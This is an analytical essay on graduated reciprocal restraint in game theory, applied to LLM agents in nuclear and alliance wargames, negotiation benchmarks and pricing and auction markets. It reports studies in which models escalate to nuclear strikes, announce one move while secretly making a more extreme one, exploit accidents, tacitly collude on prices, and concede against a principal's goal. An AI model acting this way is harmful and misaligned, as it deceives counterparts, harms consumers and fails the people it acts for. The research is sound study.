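Take the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 again, in a contest with no end in sight. Two sides are holding back and earning 3 a round. If one of them pushes once and then goes back to restraint, it gains 2, because it earns 5 in place of 3. In the next round the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − g, and the pusher, which is holding back again, earns 0 in place of 3. Its expected loss is 3(1 − g). Pushing doesn't pay if

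3(1 − g) ≥ 2, so g can be at most 1/3.

Constant pushing sets a looser limit. It earns 5 when the generous player forgives and 1 when it doesn't, for an average of 1 + 4g. That exceeds 3 only if g is above one half. The lower limit applies, so a player can safely forgive one push in three. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) gives the same rate for these payoffs. At exactly one third, a rival neither gains nor loses by pushing once, so a cautious player would stay slightly below that rate.

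When two players both forgive at this rate, a mistake leads to an average of two reprisals before the feud ends. Shorter contests allow less forgiveness. The maximum rate falls to 26% if each round has a 90% chance of being followed by another, and to zero if that chance is two in three. In the model with benefit b and cost c, the same reasoning gives a maximum of 1 − c/b for a long contest. With c = 1, that is two-thirds when b = 3 and one-third when b = 1.5.

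People respond to generosity much as the theory suggests. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar found in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction* that accidental errors lowered cooperation when a partner played strict tit-for-tat. Klapwijk and Van Lange ran two studies, one using a parcel-delivery game, in *Promoting Cooperation and Trust in “Noisy” Situations*. They found that generosity protected trust and cooperation from such errors better than tit-for-tat did, and they argue that it works by showing the partner that they are trusted.

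### When the sides disagree about who started it

Contrite tit-for-tat lets a player repair its own mistake by accepting retaliation for it. Each player has a good or bad standing. A player falls into bad standing by pushing without provocation and regains good standing by holding back. Pushing against a player in bad standing is legitimate, so a contrite player in bad standing doesn't retaliate. In the table, B accepts A's reprisal in round 3, and the conflict is over by round 4. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared contrition with generosity when players make random errors in carrying out their choices. According to Herrera and Kydd, both coped well, but contrition did better once the error rate passed 1%.

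The method depends on both sides agreeing about who was at fault. Suppose B holds back in round 2, but A mistakes this for a push. A retaliates in round 3, believing that B is in bad standing. B knows it did nothing wrong, so it sees A's retaliation as unprovoked and retaliates in round 4. A sees that as a second offence. Each believes itself innocent throughout, and they keep retaliating in turn, as tit-for-tat players do. Boerlijst and colleagues found the same weakness.

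Herrera and Kydd therefore looked for strategies that resume cooperation without an apology. Their "Don't Look Back in Anger" strategy pushes back when the other side exploits it, but returns to restraint after two rounds of mutual pushing, or if it exploited the other side in the previous round. They ran a tournament among nine strategies, with a 10% chance of each kind of error. Each side scored 5 for mutual restraint and 2 for mutual pushing. Two contrite players averaged only 2.17 against each other, barely better than constant mutual pushing, while two players of the new strategy averaged 3.89. When Herrera and Kydd let successful strategies spread, the new strategy also became the most common at most error rates.

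It earned 1.67 against a player that always pushes, less than the 1.99 earned by a strategy that retaliates after two pushes in a row and then keeps retaliating. The tournament also doesn't test generosity fairly, because its generous strategy forgave only 5% of pushes, far below the safe maximum for these payoffs.

Herrera and Kydd's historical case is the aftermath of the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The United States and China punished each other for a limited period, then resumed cooperating without ever agreeing on who was to blame. This is encouraging for two rivals in a long feud, because a first concession doesn't require either side to accept the other's account of the quarrel.

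### Late, unequal and disputed answers

Governments can find it hard to tell whether a concession has been answered. Suppose A sets a deadline, hears nothing and restores its forces. A week later, B announces a matching cut that its parliament had held up. B now sees its concession met with a build-up, which starts a feud like the one in the table. A can reduce this risk by saying in advance that a late match will reopen the exchange at the same level.

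If a rival doesn't respond to a concession, A should also lower its estimate that the rival is willing only gradually. Suppose a willing rival has a 20% chance each month of managing to respond, and an unwilling one never responds. If A begins by thinking both equally likely, it should put the chance that the rival is willing at 34% after three months without a response and 21% after six.

A country may also answer a concession with one of a different kind. Khrushchev met Kennedy's pledge on atmospheric tests partly by ending the production of strategic bombers, and Bidgood thinks that unilateral steps could lead to unequal exchanges of this kind, including ones with more than two countries. Such exchanges can benefit both sides, since each can give up what it values least. But each side knows what it gave up and can only estimate what the other's step is worth. If both sides value what they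 receive at 80% of what the giver thinks it is worth, and each returns what it believes it got, a first step of 1 brings an answer of 0.8, the next answer is 0.64, and the fifth is only 0.33. To keep the exchange level, each would have to return about a quarter more than it thinks it received. Herrera and Kydd cite earlier work in which a strategy of returning more than one received did well when players could not see each other's moves clearly.

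Sometimes the sides agree on what happened but disagree about what it means. When Soviet and Cuban forces intervened in Angola's civil war in the 1970s, it was unclear whether they had broken the rules of détente or whether those rules had never covered regional wars. Herrera and Kydd imagine an agreement to stop at 1,000 warheads. A state that goes from 990 to 1,000 would cause little alarm, while one that goes from 1,000 to 1,010 would seem to be cheating, although the two increases have almost the same military effect.

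A clear line tells both sides what counts as a match, but it also makes small overruns look like betrayals. Osgood's rule against demanding a particular response avoids that problem but leaves unclear what would count as a match. George H. W. Bush found a workable middle course in 1991, when he listed the parallel Soviet steps he hoped for without making his own depend on them.

### What each side has to be able to see

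Each side must be able to tell whether the other has taken a step and roughly what it would have done otherwise, but doesn't need to know its motives. Each must also learn of a response or a breach soon enough to withdraw its own concession before its losses grow. If a side can't tell accidental breaches from deliberate ones, it has to forgive some of them.

Generous tit-for-tat gives a rough estimate of how much cheating must be detected to deter it. Let q be the chance that a player notices a push by the other side, and g the chance that it forgives a push it notices. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a push gains 2 now and carries an expected loss of 3q(1 − g) later. The loss must be at least 2, so even a player that never forgives has to notice at least two thirds of pushes. A player that notices 80% can forgive at most one in six of those. In the model of concessions, q(1 − g) must be at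 least c/b, where c is what a side gives up by conceding and b is what the other side gains. If neither rival forgives, each needs to notice one breach in three when b = 3 and c = 1, and two in three when b = 1.5 and c = 1.

By this standard, a halt to large nuclear tests is easy to monitor and a promise about stored warheads is hard to monitor. A pause in training AI models may be closer to the warhead promise. If a side misses too many breaches, forgiving fewer of those it notices helps only up to a point. When the chance of noticing a breach is below c/b, even retaliating for every breach it notices won't deter cheating. The side then has to choose concessions whose breaches are easier to see, or ones that raise b by benefiting both sides more.

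## Do AI agents offer and return concessions?

AI agents seldom offer concessions in crisis simulations. In these experiments, a researcher describes a crisis to a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), gives it a role and a list of moves, and asks it to choose. How aggressively the agents act depends heavily on the model and on how its instructions describe the situation. Most of these experiments measure escalation and give the agents little reason to hold back together, so they are weaker evidence about graduated restraint than about aggression.

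### A dispute over Greenland

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) simulated American pressure on Denmark to give up Greenland, an autonomous territory within the Danish kingdom. Models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada, and all six chose at the same time in each of five rounds. They could choose from eight moves, four of which count as escalation: military posturing, economic pressure, aggressive public statements and threatening to leave the alliance. The other four were making an offer, appealing to an institution such as the United Nations, appealing to values or law, and conceding.

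Adl and Williams disclose a serious flaw in their data. They class 1,160 of the 3,615 game files as mock, meaning that a stand-in program seems to have produced the moves without calling a real model, and another 270 as uncertain. They count none of the games in Danish or Mandarin as real, so they rest their main conclusions on the English games. But the 77,137 English choices they analyse seem to come from all 2,572 English games, including 317 mock ones. The figures below are therefore approximate.

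The wording of the scenario had a large effect. In the English games, 10.7% of choices were escalations with the basic scenario alone. The share rose to 28.6% when the prompt raised the prospect of American coercion, but was 10.9% when it stressed international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future. All eight models became more aggressive under the coercive wording.

| Model | Escalating moves, all games | Index, basic scenario | Index, coercive wording | Weight on reciprocity |
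|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 37.5% | 0.065 | 0.248 | 0.19 |
| GLM-5.1 | 32.4% | 0.073 | 0.233 | 0.24 |
| Grok 4.2 | 32.3% | 0.089 | 0.213 | 0.22 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 27.8% | 0.053 | 0.206 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 25.2% | 0.073 | 0.207 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.5% | 0.082 | 0.162 | 1.12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.7% | 0.066 | 0.135 | 1.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.6% | 0.061 | 0.077 | 1.51 |

The first column of figures covers all the mock games, in all three languages. In the English games alone, the rates ranged from 8.4% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 31.7% for Kimi K2.6. The index is a weighted sum of the rates of lying (40%), escalating (35%) and breaking norms (25%).

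The last column bears most directly on whether models return concessions. Adl and Williams assumed that each model weighs its own gain, reciprocity, inequality, breaking norms and breaking its word, and estimated the weights that make its actual choices most likely. The reciprocity term is β·κ·Δx, where Δx is what a move gives the other player, and κ is +1 if that player's last move was cooperative, −1 if it was an escalation and 0 if it was neutral. A model with a positive β tends to help players that have just cooperated and hurt players that have just escalated.

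All eight weights are positive, so the models seem to have returned cooperation to some degree. Every model put more weight on its own gain, from 2.19 to 5.00. In a test on artificial data with known answers, the method's estimates of the weights' sizes were badly off, so the paper relies only on their signs and rank order. Even the signs could mislead, because all six players read the same scenario. If a coercive prompt makes everyone escalate in every round, each player will appear to be responding to the others. Goldstein and Freeman's Cold War data had the same weakness.

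Opening moves also seemed to matter. Games that began with offers tended to stay cooperative, and games that began with military posturing tended to get worse, much like the student pairs that Pilisuk and colleagues observed in 1965. But here again, the opening may not have caused the outcome, because a model or prompt inclined to cooperation would produce both a friendly opening and a friendly game.

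Concessions were probably rare. Adl and Williams counted the games in which the American player gained something substantial from Denmark or Greenland without escalating. They found 58 in 3,080 games, but 49 were in Danish or Mandarin, where no game counts as real. That leaves 9 out of 2,037 in English. These were one-sided gains for the United States, so they don't show rivals trading concessions.

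### Nuclear crises in which nobody conceded

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) simulated crises between two fictional nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 3 Flash led each side. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model wrote an assessment of the crisis and a forecast of its rival's next move. It then announced a move and secretly chose one, which could differ from the one it had announced.

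The models chose from 30 options, which Payne ranked from complete surrender at −95 to all-out nuclear war at 1,000. They saw descriptions of the options but not the numbers. Eight options were concessions, the smallest a symbolic gesture of restraint at −5, and no model chose any of them in any game. The mildest move any model made was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, at 0, which models chose 45 times, or 6.9% of the time. Returning forces is arguably a concession for a side that has advanced, though Payne classes it as the status quo. Otherwise, a model that de-escalated was only attacking or threatening less than before.

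Payne calls the result puzzling and somewhat alarming. He suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

His scoring offers a simpler explanation. After each turn, territory shifts towards the side that chose the higher option, in proportion to the gap between the two, and a side that gets five points ahead wins outright. A side that makes a concession alone loses ground, while equal concessions leave the balance unchanged. In the simple model of concessions, b, the gain from a rival's restraint, therefore equals c, the loss from one's own, so a concession breaks even only if the rival is certain to match it. Mutual restraint also spared both sides' forces and avoided accidents, but neither benefit counted directly towards winning.

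The prompts also discouraged concessions. In a scenario about alliances, models were told that backing down would look weak and set off defections. In another, they were told that the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated would face annihilation. Models that refused to concede may have been following these instructions. Still, it is striking that no model tried a gesture at −5 in 329 turns, since it would have given up almost nothing on a scale that runs to 1,000.

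Threats didn't usually produce concessions either. Opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after a move at the nuclear level, which includes threats and alerts, and 18% of the time after the use of nuclear weapons.

#### What happened to the restrained player

GPT-5.2 was the most restrained model in games with no deadline, and it lost all four that it played against the other two models. Its opponents rated it highly credible, so they believed it would hold back and took advantage by pushing harder.

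GPT-5.2 escalated much less when it played against itself. In the alliance scenario, two copies played all 40 turns and never went further than announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons, although one side slowly lost territory. The game between two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reached nuclear use by turn 4 and was over by turn 7. Whether a player's restraint was returned depended mostly on the opponent, as it did among Pilisuk's students.

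GPT-5.2 escalated further when games had a deadline. Four of the seven scenarios limited play to between 12 and 20 turns, and GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games against other models in those scenarios. The median of its most extreme moves rose from 175 without a deadline (deploying tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900 with one (between a threat against major cities and a final warning before a strategic strike).

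In one of these games, GPT-5.2 announced a nuclear threat on turn 18 but carried out only a conventional attack. On turn 19, one turn before the deadline, it chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes, describing them as "strictly limited to military targets". Gemini 3 Flash had forecast a conventional attack, citing its rival's record of unfulfilled threats. The simulation, which sometimes raises a nuclear move by a few steps to represent an accident, turned these strikes into all-out war.

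Payne notes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories in those scenarios, so time pressure may not be what made the model dangerous. One deadline scenario described an imminent nuclear attack, and in another, defeat would mean the end of the government. Either could increase violence even without a deadline. Still, a deadline creates a known last step, after which restraint can't be rewarded, and half of the 12 deadline games ended within two turns of the deadline.

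#### Promises and accidents

Claude Sonnet 4's announcements became less reliable as the stakes rose. Its moves below 200 on the scale matched its announcements 84% of the time. Between 200 and 500, 70% of its moves went further than it had announced, and above 500, 60% did. Part of this pattern comes from sorting moves by size, since extreme moves are more likely to have overshot an announcement. But Payne found that its opponents failed to adapt, even though they could see its recent record. Wheeler's objection to GRIT applies here, since a rival that keeps its word on small matters may not keep it on large ones.

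Accidents happened in 86% of the games. Only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental, though it could tell its rival in a public statement. Strategies such as contrite tit-for-tat depend on players accepting blame for their own mistakes, but some of the models' private reasoning did the opposite. After one accident, GPT-5.2 wrote that its rival might now believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably, and treated this as an opportunity.

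### Settings and prompts that lower escalation

A model can become less aggressive through changes much simpler than new training. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) had one small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, play all eight countries in a 14-day wargame that began without a crisis. Each day, each country could choose from 27 actions. Peace moves scored as low as −2, and a nuclear attack scored 60. The researchers averaged the scores over ten runs of each version of the game.

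The researchers first changed the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. They then tried adding a few lines to the prompt. One addition summarised research on escalation. Two others asked the model to write private thoughts before acting, one about balancing its goals against risk and the other about ways to de-escalate.

| Version | Average escalation score | Change |
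|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.0, original prompt | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Reflection on goals and risk | 4.61 | −28% |
| Reflection on de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

Giving the model a summary of research lowered the score by only 8%, far less than having it think about de-escalation in its own words. The temperature result suggests that the model's most likely choices were fairly mild and that much of the escalation came from unlikely ones. Since one nuclear attack scores 60, a few such choices can make up most of an average score.

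Even the calmer versions escalated somewhat. On the last day, the score was 11.1 in the original version and about 6.5 with the de-escalation prompt. The agents also made more peace moves. Elbaum and Panter didn't assess whether the countries achieved their goals, and a country could have lowered its score by giving in. The study is therefore good evidence that a user can make agents less aggressive, at least in one small model, but poor evidence about whether the agents responded to each other's peace moves.

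Elbaum and Panter took their wargame from Rivera and colleagues' *Escalation risks from language models in military and diplomatic decision-making* (2024), which did much to start this line of work. Rivera's team tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, in games that began with a neutral scenario, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five escalated at first, none de-escalated over the course of a game, and they escalated unpredictably. GPT-4-Base was the worst, and it was the only model without the usual training on human ratings of its answers. That training may discourage escalation, though five models are too few to be sure.

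People may also be less aggressive than models in such games. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis.

### Repeated games

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is a contest without the stories about missiles and alliances found in crisis simulations, and it gives both players a reason to cooperate. In 2025, Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran tournaments of the game with models from three companies and collected nearly 32,000 decisions. According to Payne's summary, OpenAI's models kept cooperating, which was disastrous for them against hostile players. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that defected, while Anthropic's Claude was more flexible.

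Whether language models cooperate first, copy their opponent or forgive depends on the model. OpenAI's models came closest to cooperating first and forgiving, and they seem to have forgiven more often than is safe. Gemini copied an opponent's hostility but didn't reliably return its restraint, so a small first concession would have been wasted on it.

According to Adl and Williams, other experiments support the same conclusion. Elif Akata and colleagues found in 2023 that models return both friendly and hostile moves in repeated games. Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes found in 2024 that Claude would accept a loss to punish another player, while GPT-4o would not. In CoopEval, a 2026 benchmark, leading models tended to defect in many one-round dilemmas but could move towards cooperation if the rules or the framing changed. One-round results matter less for graduated restraint, which relies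 on repeated rounds.

A player can safely concede first if it knows it faces a model that returns cooperation, but a model that exploits cooperators would take the concession and give nothing back. A player that doesn't know which kind of model it faces has to find out by making a small concession first.

### Learning to reciprocate, and choosing GRIT

Developers can try to change the habits a model picked up from text. Reinforcement learning shifts an agent's behaviour towards whatever has earned it more reward, so in principle it can teach reciprocity. Against a tit-for-tat player, restraint earns more than constant pushing if the contest is likely to continue, so training against such a player rewards restraint.

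Two agents that learn together can get stuck competing, because neither earns more reward by conceding alone. One way out is to begin with partners that already reciprocate. Another is to reward an agent for how its moves change what its partner learns, which researchers call opponent shaping.

*ALSO* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) takes an easier route. It leaves the language model unchanged and uses an algorithm that learns which of 12 strategies a conversational agent should use at each turn. One of the 12 is GRIT, with a reference to Osgood's book. Under this strategy, an agent facing deadlock or high tension should announce and carry out a small unilateral step, invite an answer without demanding one, and increase cooperation gradually if the other side responds. It should also keep its "ability to retreat if exploited", which makes the strategy closer to the stricter general method than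 to Osgood's rule about continuing without an answer.

Before each turn, a small neural network uses the conversation so far to predict how well each strategy would do. The algorithm multiplies each strategy's previous score by 0.9 and adds the new prediction, so older predictions count for less. It then picks a strategy at random, with probability proportional to e raised to ten times the strategy's score. A strategy that scores 0.1 higher than another is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to be picked. After the turn, another language model grades the agent on seven measures, including progress towards its goal and the state of the relationship, and the network learns from the grade.

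Li and colleagues tested the system on Sotopia, a set of 90 two-person scenarios that include negotiations and quarrels. On the 14 hardest, the system raised the overall score from 3.02 without any strategies to 3.53, and the relationship score, which runs from −5 to 5, from 1.32 to 2.43. The best rival method scored 3.43 overall. On the full set, the system's lead over that method was smaller, at 3.89 against 3.85.

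The experiments don't isolate the effect of GRIT, because they never gave an agent GRIT alone or removed only GRIT from the menu. Agents that used GRIT averaged 3.90 over 58 cases, compared with 3.79 for agents with no strategy and 4.00 for the two best strategies. But the algorithm chose GRIT when it expected GRIT to work, so these averages reflect the conversations in which GRIT was chosen as much as its effect on them. Variety seems to matter more than any one strategy. When the researchers kept 12 instructions but drew them from two families of strategy instead of six, the overall score dropped from 3.91 to 3.01, no better than having no strategies.

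### Conceding on someone else's behalf

Li and colleagues' main example of GRIT also shows what can go wrong when an agent using it acts for a principal. An agent called Sophia owns a house, and her goal is to tell her cousin's partner, Jasmine, that she is no longer welcome there. Jasmine's goal is to stay on good terms and keep living there. Without strategies, the two repeat themselves until time runs out, and the score is zero. With strategies, Sophia offers to let Jasmine stay a little longer, Jasmine promises to start looking for another place, and they agree on a couple more weeks. The score is about 0.89 out of 1.

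Li and colleagues credit a GRIT instruction on turn 8 with the breakthrough, but the instruction they print for that part of the conversation is about trading on different priorities, which is another of their strategies. The grading is a bigger problem. Progress towards the agent's own goal is one of seven equally weighted measures, so an agent can score well by being pleasant while conceding. If Sophia were acting for a homeowner who wanted Jasmine out that day, she could get a high score without getting Jasmine to leave.

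The menu also includes a trick that looks like GRIT, an instruction to offer a small concession early to create a sense of obligation, because this "often yields larger returns". A delegate that returned every concession generously would be easy to exploit this way unless it counted only what it actually received. In the conversations that Li and colleagues ran, nobody was assigned to exploit a conciliatory agent, so the results don't show how well the instruction to retreat protects one.

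A delegate's restraint also depends on wording that its principal may not think about. In Elbaum and Panter's wargame, fewer than 50 extra words cut the escalation score by more than half. In the Greenland game, a change of framing multiplied the escalation rate by 2.7, and the choice of model changed it by a factor of almost four. The experimenters wrote these prompts, but a delegate in a real negotiation also reads messages from the other side. A rival that mentions a deadline, a threat or a norm of fairness might shift the delegate's behaviour in the same way, though these experiments didn't test that.

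The stakes in all this work are imaginary, whereas human subjects play for small amounts of real money. It isn't clear which way this biases the results, since a model may treat a nuclear war as a move in a game or may follow its safety training more closely than it would in a long commercial task. Adl and Williams also had no human players to compare their models with, so a high escalation rate may partly reflect the eight moves the models could choose from.

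Payne recommends testing models under different time pressures, because a model that looks safely restrained in one setting may not be in another. A test of whether an agent can make concessions for a principal would also need a real gain from mutual restraint, which Payne's scoring lacks. It would need some opponents that match concessions and some that accept them without conceding anything in return, and a score based on what the principal ended up with.

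## May an agent hold back for its client in a bidding war?

An agent can sometimes save its client money by holding back, if the auction gives its rival a chance to do the same. But in a bidding war, unlike an arms race, the extra money the two sides spend goes to the seller, whom competition law protects.

### A contest with no room for small steps

The economist Martin Shubik described a trap in *The Dollar Auction game* (1971). An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the runner-up must also pay their bid and gets nothing.

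Suppose the prize is $100 and bids rise by $5. Ann has bid $55 and Bob $60. If Ann quits, she still pays her $55. If she bids $65 and Bob quits, she gains $35. Bob then faces the same choice, and the bids keep rising. When Ann has bid $95 and Bob $100, she loses $95 if she quits but only $5 if she wins at $105, so the bidding passes the value of the prize. *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (Conversable Economist, 2011) reports that Shubik liked to run the game at parties because a lively crowd doesn't start calculating until at least two people have bid.

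By then calculation doesn't help much. Each raise adds $10 to what Ann has already committed and wins her $100 if Bob quits, so it is worth making whenever she thinks there is more than a one-in-ten chance that he will. This is true whether the bidding is at $55 or $555. If each of them has exactly a one-in-ten chance of quitting at every turn, they will make nine more raises on average after $55 and $60, at a combined cost of another $90.

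Theorists disagree with Shubik about how badly this has to end. *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction* (Ødegaard and Zheng, 2017) shows that if the bidders play an equilibrium (strategies that nobody gains by changing alone), then on average the auctioneer can't collect more than the prize is worth. In some equilibria, two bidders escalate until they have used up everything they could have gained. Bidders do better in equilibria where a third stays in and the lowest of the three always outbids the other two. *On the Rationality of Escalation* (2010) finds another kind of equilibrium, in which one bidder always continues and the other always stops. In this game, a bidder therefore gains from a reputation for never quitting and loses from a reputation for restraint.

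A concession is nearly useless here. Ann can hold back only by not raising, which ends the auction. Bob then takes the $100 and has no later move in which to reciprocate. Bob, who is ahead, can't concede either, because he can't withdraw his bid. Ann may still be wise to quit, since the two have already committed $115 for a $100 prize and every raise increases their joint loss, but she would do it to cut her losses. A client whose agent might enter such a contest needs to set a limit on total spending before the first bid, or tell the agent to stay out.

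### Contests with a next round

In many advertising auctions, bidders have plenty of chances to respond to each other's bids. Suppose two shops' agents compete for 10,000 advertising slots a day on the same website. Each slot is worth $2 to either shop, and the winner pays its own bid. Both agents bid about $1.90 and each wins half the slots, for a profit of about 10 cents a slot.

One agent now limits its bids to $1 on 100 of those slots, say the ones shown to readers in a single town. It was making $5 a day there and could lose that. If the rival also drops to $1, each shop makes $50 a day on those slots, a gain of $45. The agent therefore needs only a one-in-ten chance of a match to break even, and it will know within hours whether the rival has matched. Auctions of several licences at once offer a similar opening, because each bidder can leave some of them to the other.

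But the website used to collect $190 for those 100 slots and now collects $100, so the shops' combined gain of $90 is the website's loss. If the shops reached this point by agreement, they would be colluding against the website.

### Mannesmann's opening bid

On 28 October 1999 the German telecoms regulator auctioned ten blocks of mobile-phone spectrum among the country's four operators. Observers expected the auction to last for days. *Low Price Equilibrium in Multi-Unit Auctions* (Grimm, Riedel and Wolfstetter, 2001) lists the bids round by round. Mannesmann opened with DM 36.36 million for each of blocks 1 to 5, DM 40 million for each of blocks 6 to 9, and DM 56 million for block 10, which was larger.

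A new bid had to beat the old one by at least 10%, and 36.36 plus 10% is almost exactly 40. T-Mobil, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, bid DM 40.01 million on each of the first five blocks and did not bid on the others. Nobody bid in the third round, so the two companies split the spectrum for about DM 416 million. Klemperer (2002) reports in *What Really Matters in Auction Design* that one of T-Mobil's managers said there had been no agreement, but that the company had "interpreted Mannesman's first bid as an offer".

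T-Mobil's answer was also hard to reverse, because under the auction's rules a bidder that cut the number of blocks it was bidding on could not raise it again. By bidding on five, T-Mobil gave up any chance of a sixth.

Economists disagree about whether this was collusion. Klemperer thinks it was, since each company knew that the other would retaliate if it bid on the other's half. Grimm and colleagues, who had advised one of the bidders, think that each could have stopped at five out of pure self-interest. A sixth block is worth less to a company than its fifth, so if one company takes a sixth, the other will win one back at a higher price, and the first ends up paying more for the same five. In their simplified model with two bidders, an even split at a low price is the only stable outcome. They also suggest that Mannesmann opened high to drive out the two smaller operators, which already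 had spare spectrum.

The seller got a low price on either account. Klemperer adds that such conduct is hard to challenge legally and that sellers would do better to change the auction, for instance by ending it with a round of sealed bids.

Bidders can use the same channel for threats. In an American spectrum auction in 1996 and 1997, U.S. West was competing with McLeod for lot 378, a licence in Rochester, Minnesota. It bid $313,378 and $62,378 on two Iowa licences that McLeod had seemed certain to win. Most bids were in round thousands, so McLeod understood the last three digits as a reference to lot 378 and dropped out of Rochester.

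### Valassis ends a price war, or tries to

In the United States, a company can break the law by offering restraint to a competitor, even if the competitor refuses. Valassis and News America were the only two American publishers of the coupon booklets that come inside Sunday newspapers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, described the case in its complaint, *In the Matter of Valassis Communications, Inc* (2006).

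In June 2001 Valassis raised its minimum price from $6.00 to $6.30 per page for every thousand booklets, expecting News America to follow. News America kept its prices down and took customers. Valassis stuck to the higher price for eight months and then gave up. By 2004 the two had driven the price below $5.

Valassis tried again on 22 July 2004, during a conference call with stock analysts that it knew News America would follow. Its chief executive said that the company would stop trying to win back half the market and settle for its current share, in the mid-40s. It would quote News America's customers no less than $6, well above the going rate, and would defend its own customers at any price. The lower quotes it had already sent to four of News America's customers would expire on 1 August. Valassis expected to see "concrete evidence" of its rival's intentions "in short order". If News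 America kept pursuing Valassis's customers, the price war would resume.

This was close to a textbook case of graduated restraint, with a public first step, an invitation, a test of the answer and a stopping rule. The FTC treated it as an invitation to collude, though it had no evidence that News America accepted. The *Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2006) gives three reasons. It can be hard to tell whether a rival has accepted such an offer. The rival learns from even a rejected offer what the first company wants, which may help the two coordinate later. And banning such offers deters conduct with no legitimate business purpose.

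The FTC concluded that speaking publicly on the call was no defence by itself. Companies may not mislead investors about important facts, so News America may have found the public offer more believable than a private one. Osgood wanted leaders to announce their concessions for much the same reason. Valassis settled without admitting to breaking the law, and accepted a 20-year order not to invite a competitor to fix prices or divide customers. The order still allowed it to disclose anything that securities law required.

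### Pricing agents that find high prices unaided

AI agents can reach the same result without a conference call. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two GPT-4 agents each set the price of one company's product for 300 rounds. Each saw both prices and its own sales and profit, but they couldn't talk to each other. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention coordination.

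The agents set prices well above the competitive level in both versions of the experiment. In one, the instructions repeated the importance of profit, and the two companies' combined profit came close to what a monopolist owning both would have earned. In the other, the instructions pointed out that a lower price usually sells more, and prices were lower. The agents tended to follow each other's price changes for several rounds. When the researchers returned to an earlier point in the experiment and added a sentence to an agent's notes about avoiding price wars, it set substantially higher prices. A 2026 revision reports similar results with the newer GPT-5.2, and also in first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid.

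A company loses unusually little profit by raising its price a few cents above the competitive price, which may help explain how easily agents leave that price. It loses some customers but earns more from the rest, and the two effects nearly cancel. In the simple model of concessions, by contrast, the loss was proportional to the size of the step, so a smaller step didn't improve the odds. The table applies this to the four-company market in Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The percentages are calculated from Lee's demand formula.

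| One company raises its price by | Its profit if nobody follows | Its profit if all three rivals follow | Chance of a match it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −1.4% | +15% | 9% |
| 0.72, to the monopoly price | −77% | +147% | 34% |

Lee tested four small models from different developers in this market, running each combination 20 times for 200 rounds. When all four companies used the same model, Claude captured 79% of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing, Gemini 72% and DeepSeek 24%. The GPT agents captured none, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level.

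When different models competed, Gemini opened with the highest prices and pulled its rivals' prices up, but Claude and DeepSeek priced a few cents below it and took more of the gains. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut only about one time in five, so it usually kept making concessions even when its rivals didn't match them.

The results depend heavily on how companies set up their agents. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found high prices when two agents chose a price every round with the full record of their rival's prices. Prices moved towards the competitive level when agents worked from summaries of their own profits and only occasionally updated the spread of prices they drew from. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that agents coordinate less well when one is more patient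 than the other, because the impatient one has more reason to undercut.

Evidence from real markets is more limited. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations and pricing software that predates language models. It found that profit margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted the software, but not when only one did.

### How competition authorities treat such agents

Competition law has long relied on finding an agreement, and Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, kept to that standard in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*. American conspiracy law still requires a "meeting of the minds", but competitors could have one without meeting, for example if each feeds confidential data into the same pricing model, knowing that the data will shape the prices it recommends to the others. Glad said the intent lies in the human decision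 to contribute to such a system and rely on it, and warned companies that "The model did it" would not satisfy his department.

Since November 2025, for example, a settlement has required RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, to use rental data at least a year old, report prices no more narrowly than by state, and accept a court-appointed monitor. That case was civil, and the law firm A&O Shearman points out in *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI powered pricing tools* that no court has yet tested criminal liability for using pricing algorithms.

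European authorities also hold companies responsible for their software. In 2016 the EU's highest court ruled that Lithuanian travel agencies could be liable if they knew of and accepted an automatic cap on discounts in their shared booking system (Mondaq, *Europe Steps Up Antitrust Enforcement Against Algorithmic Pricing*). The same year, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) pursued two poster sellers who had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and had programmed their repricing software to carry out the agreement. The evidence included emails complaining when the software malfunctioned (Mondaq, *Algorithmic Pricing And AI-Powered Evidence Avoidance*).

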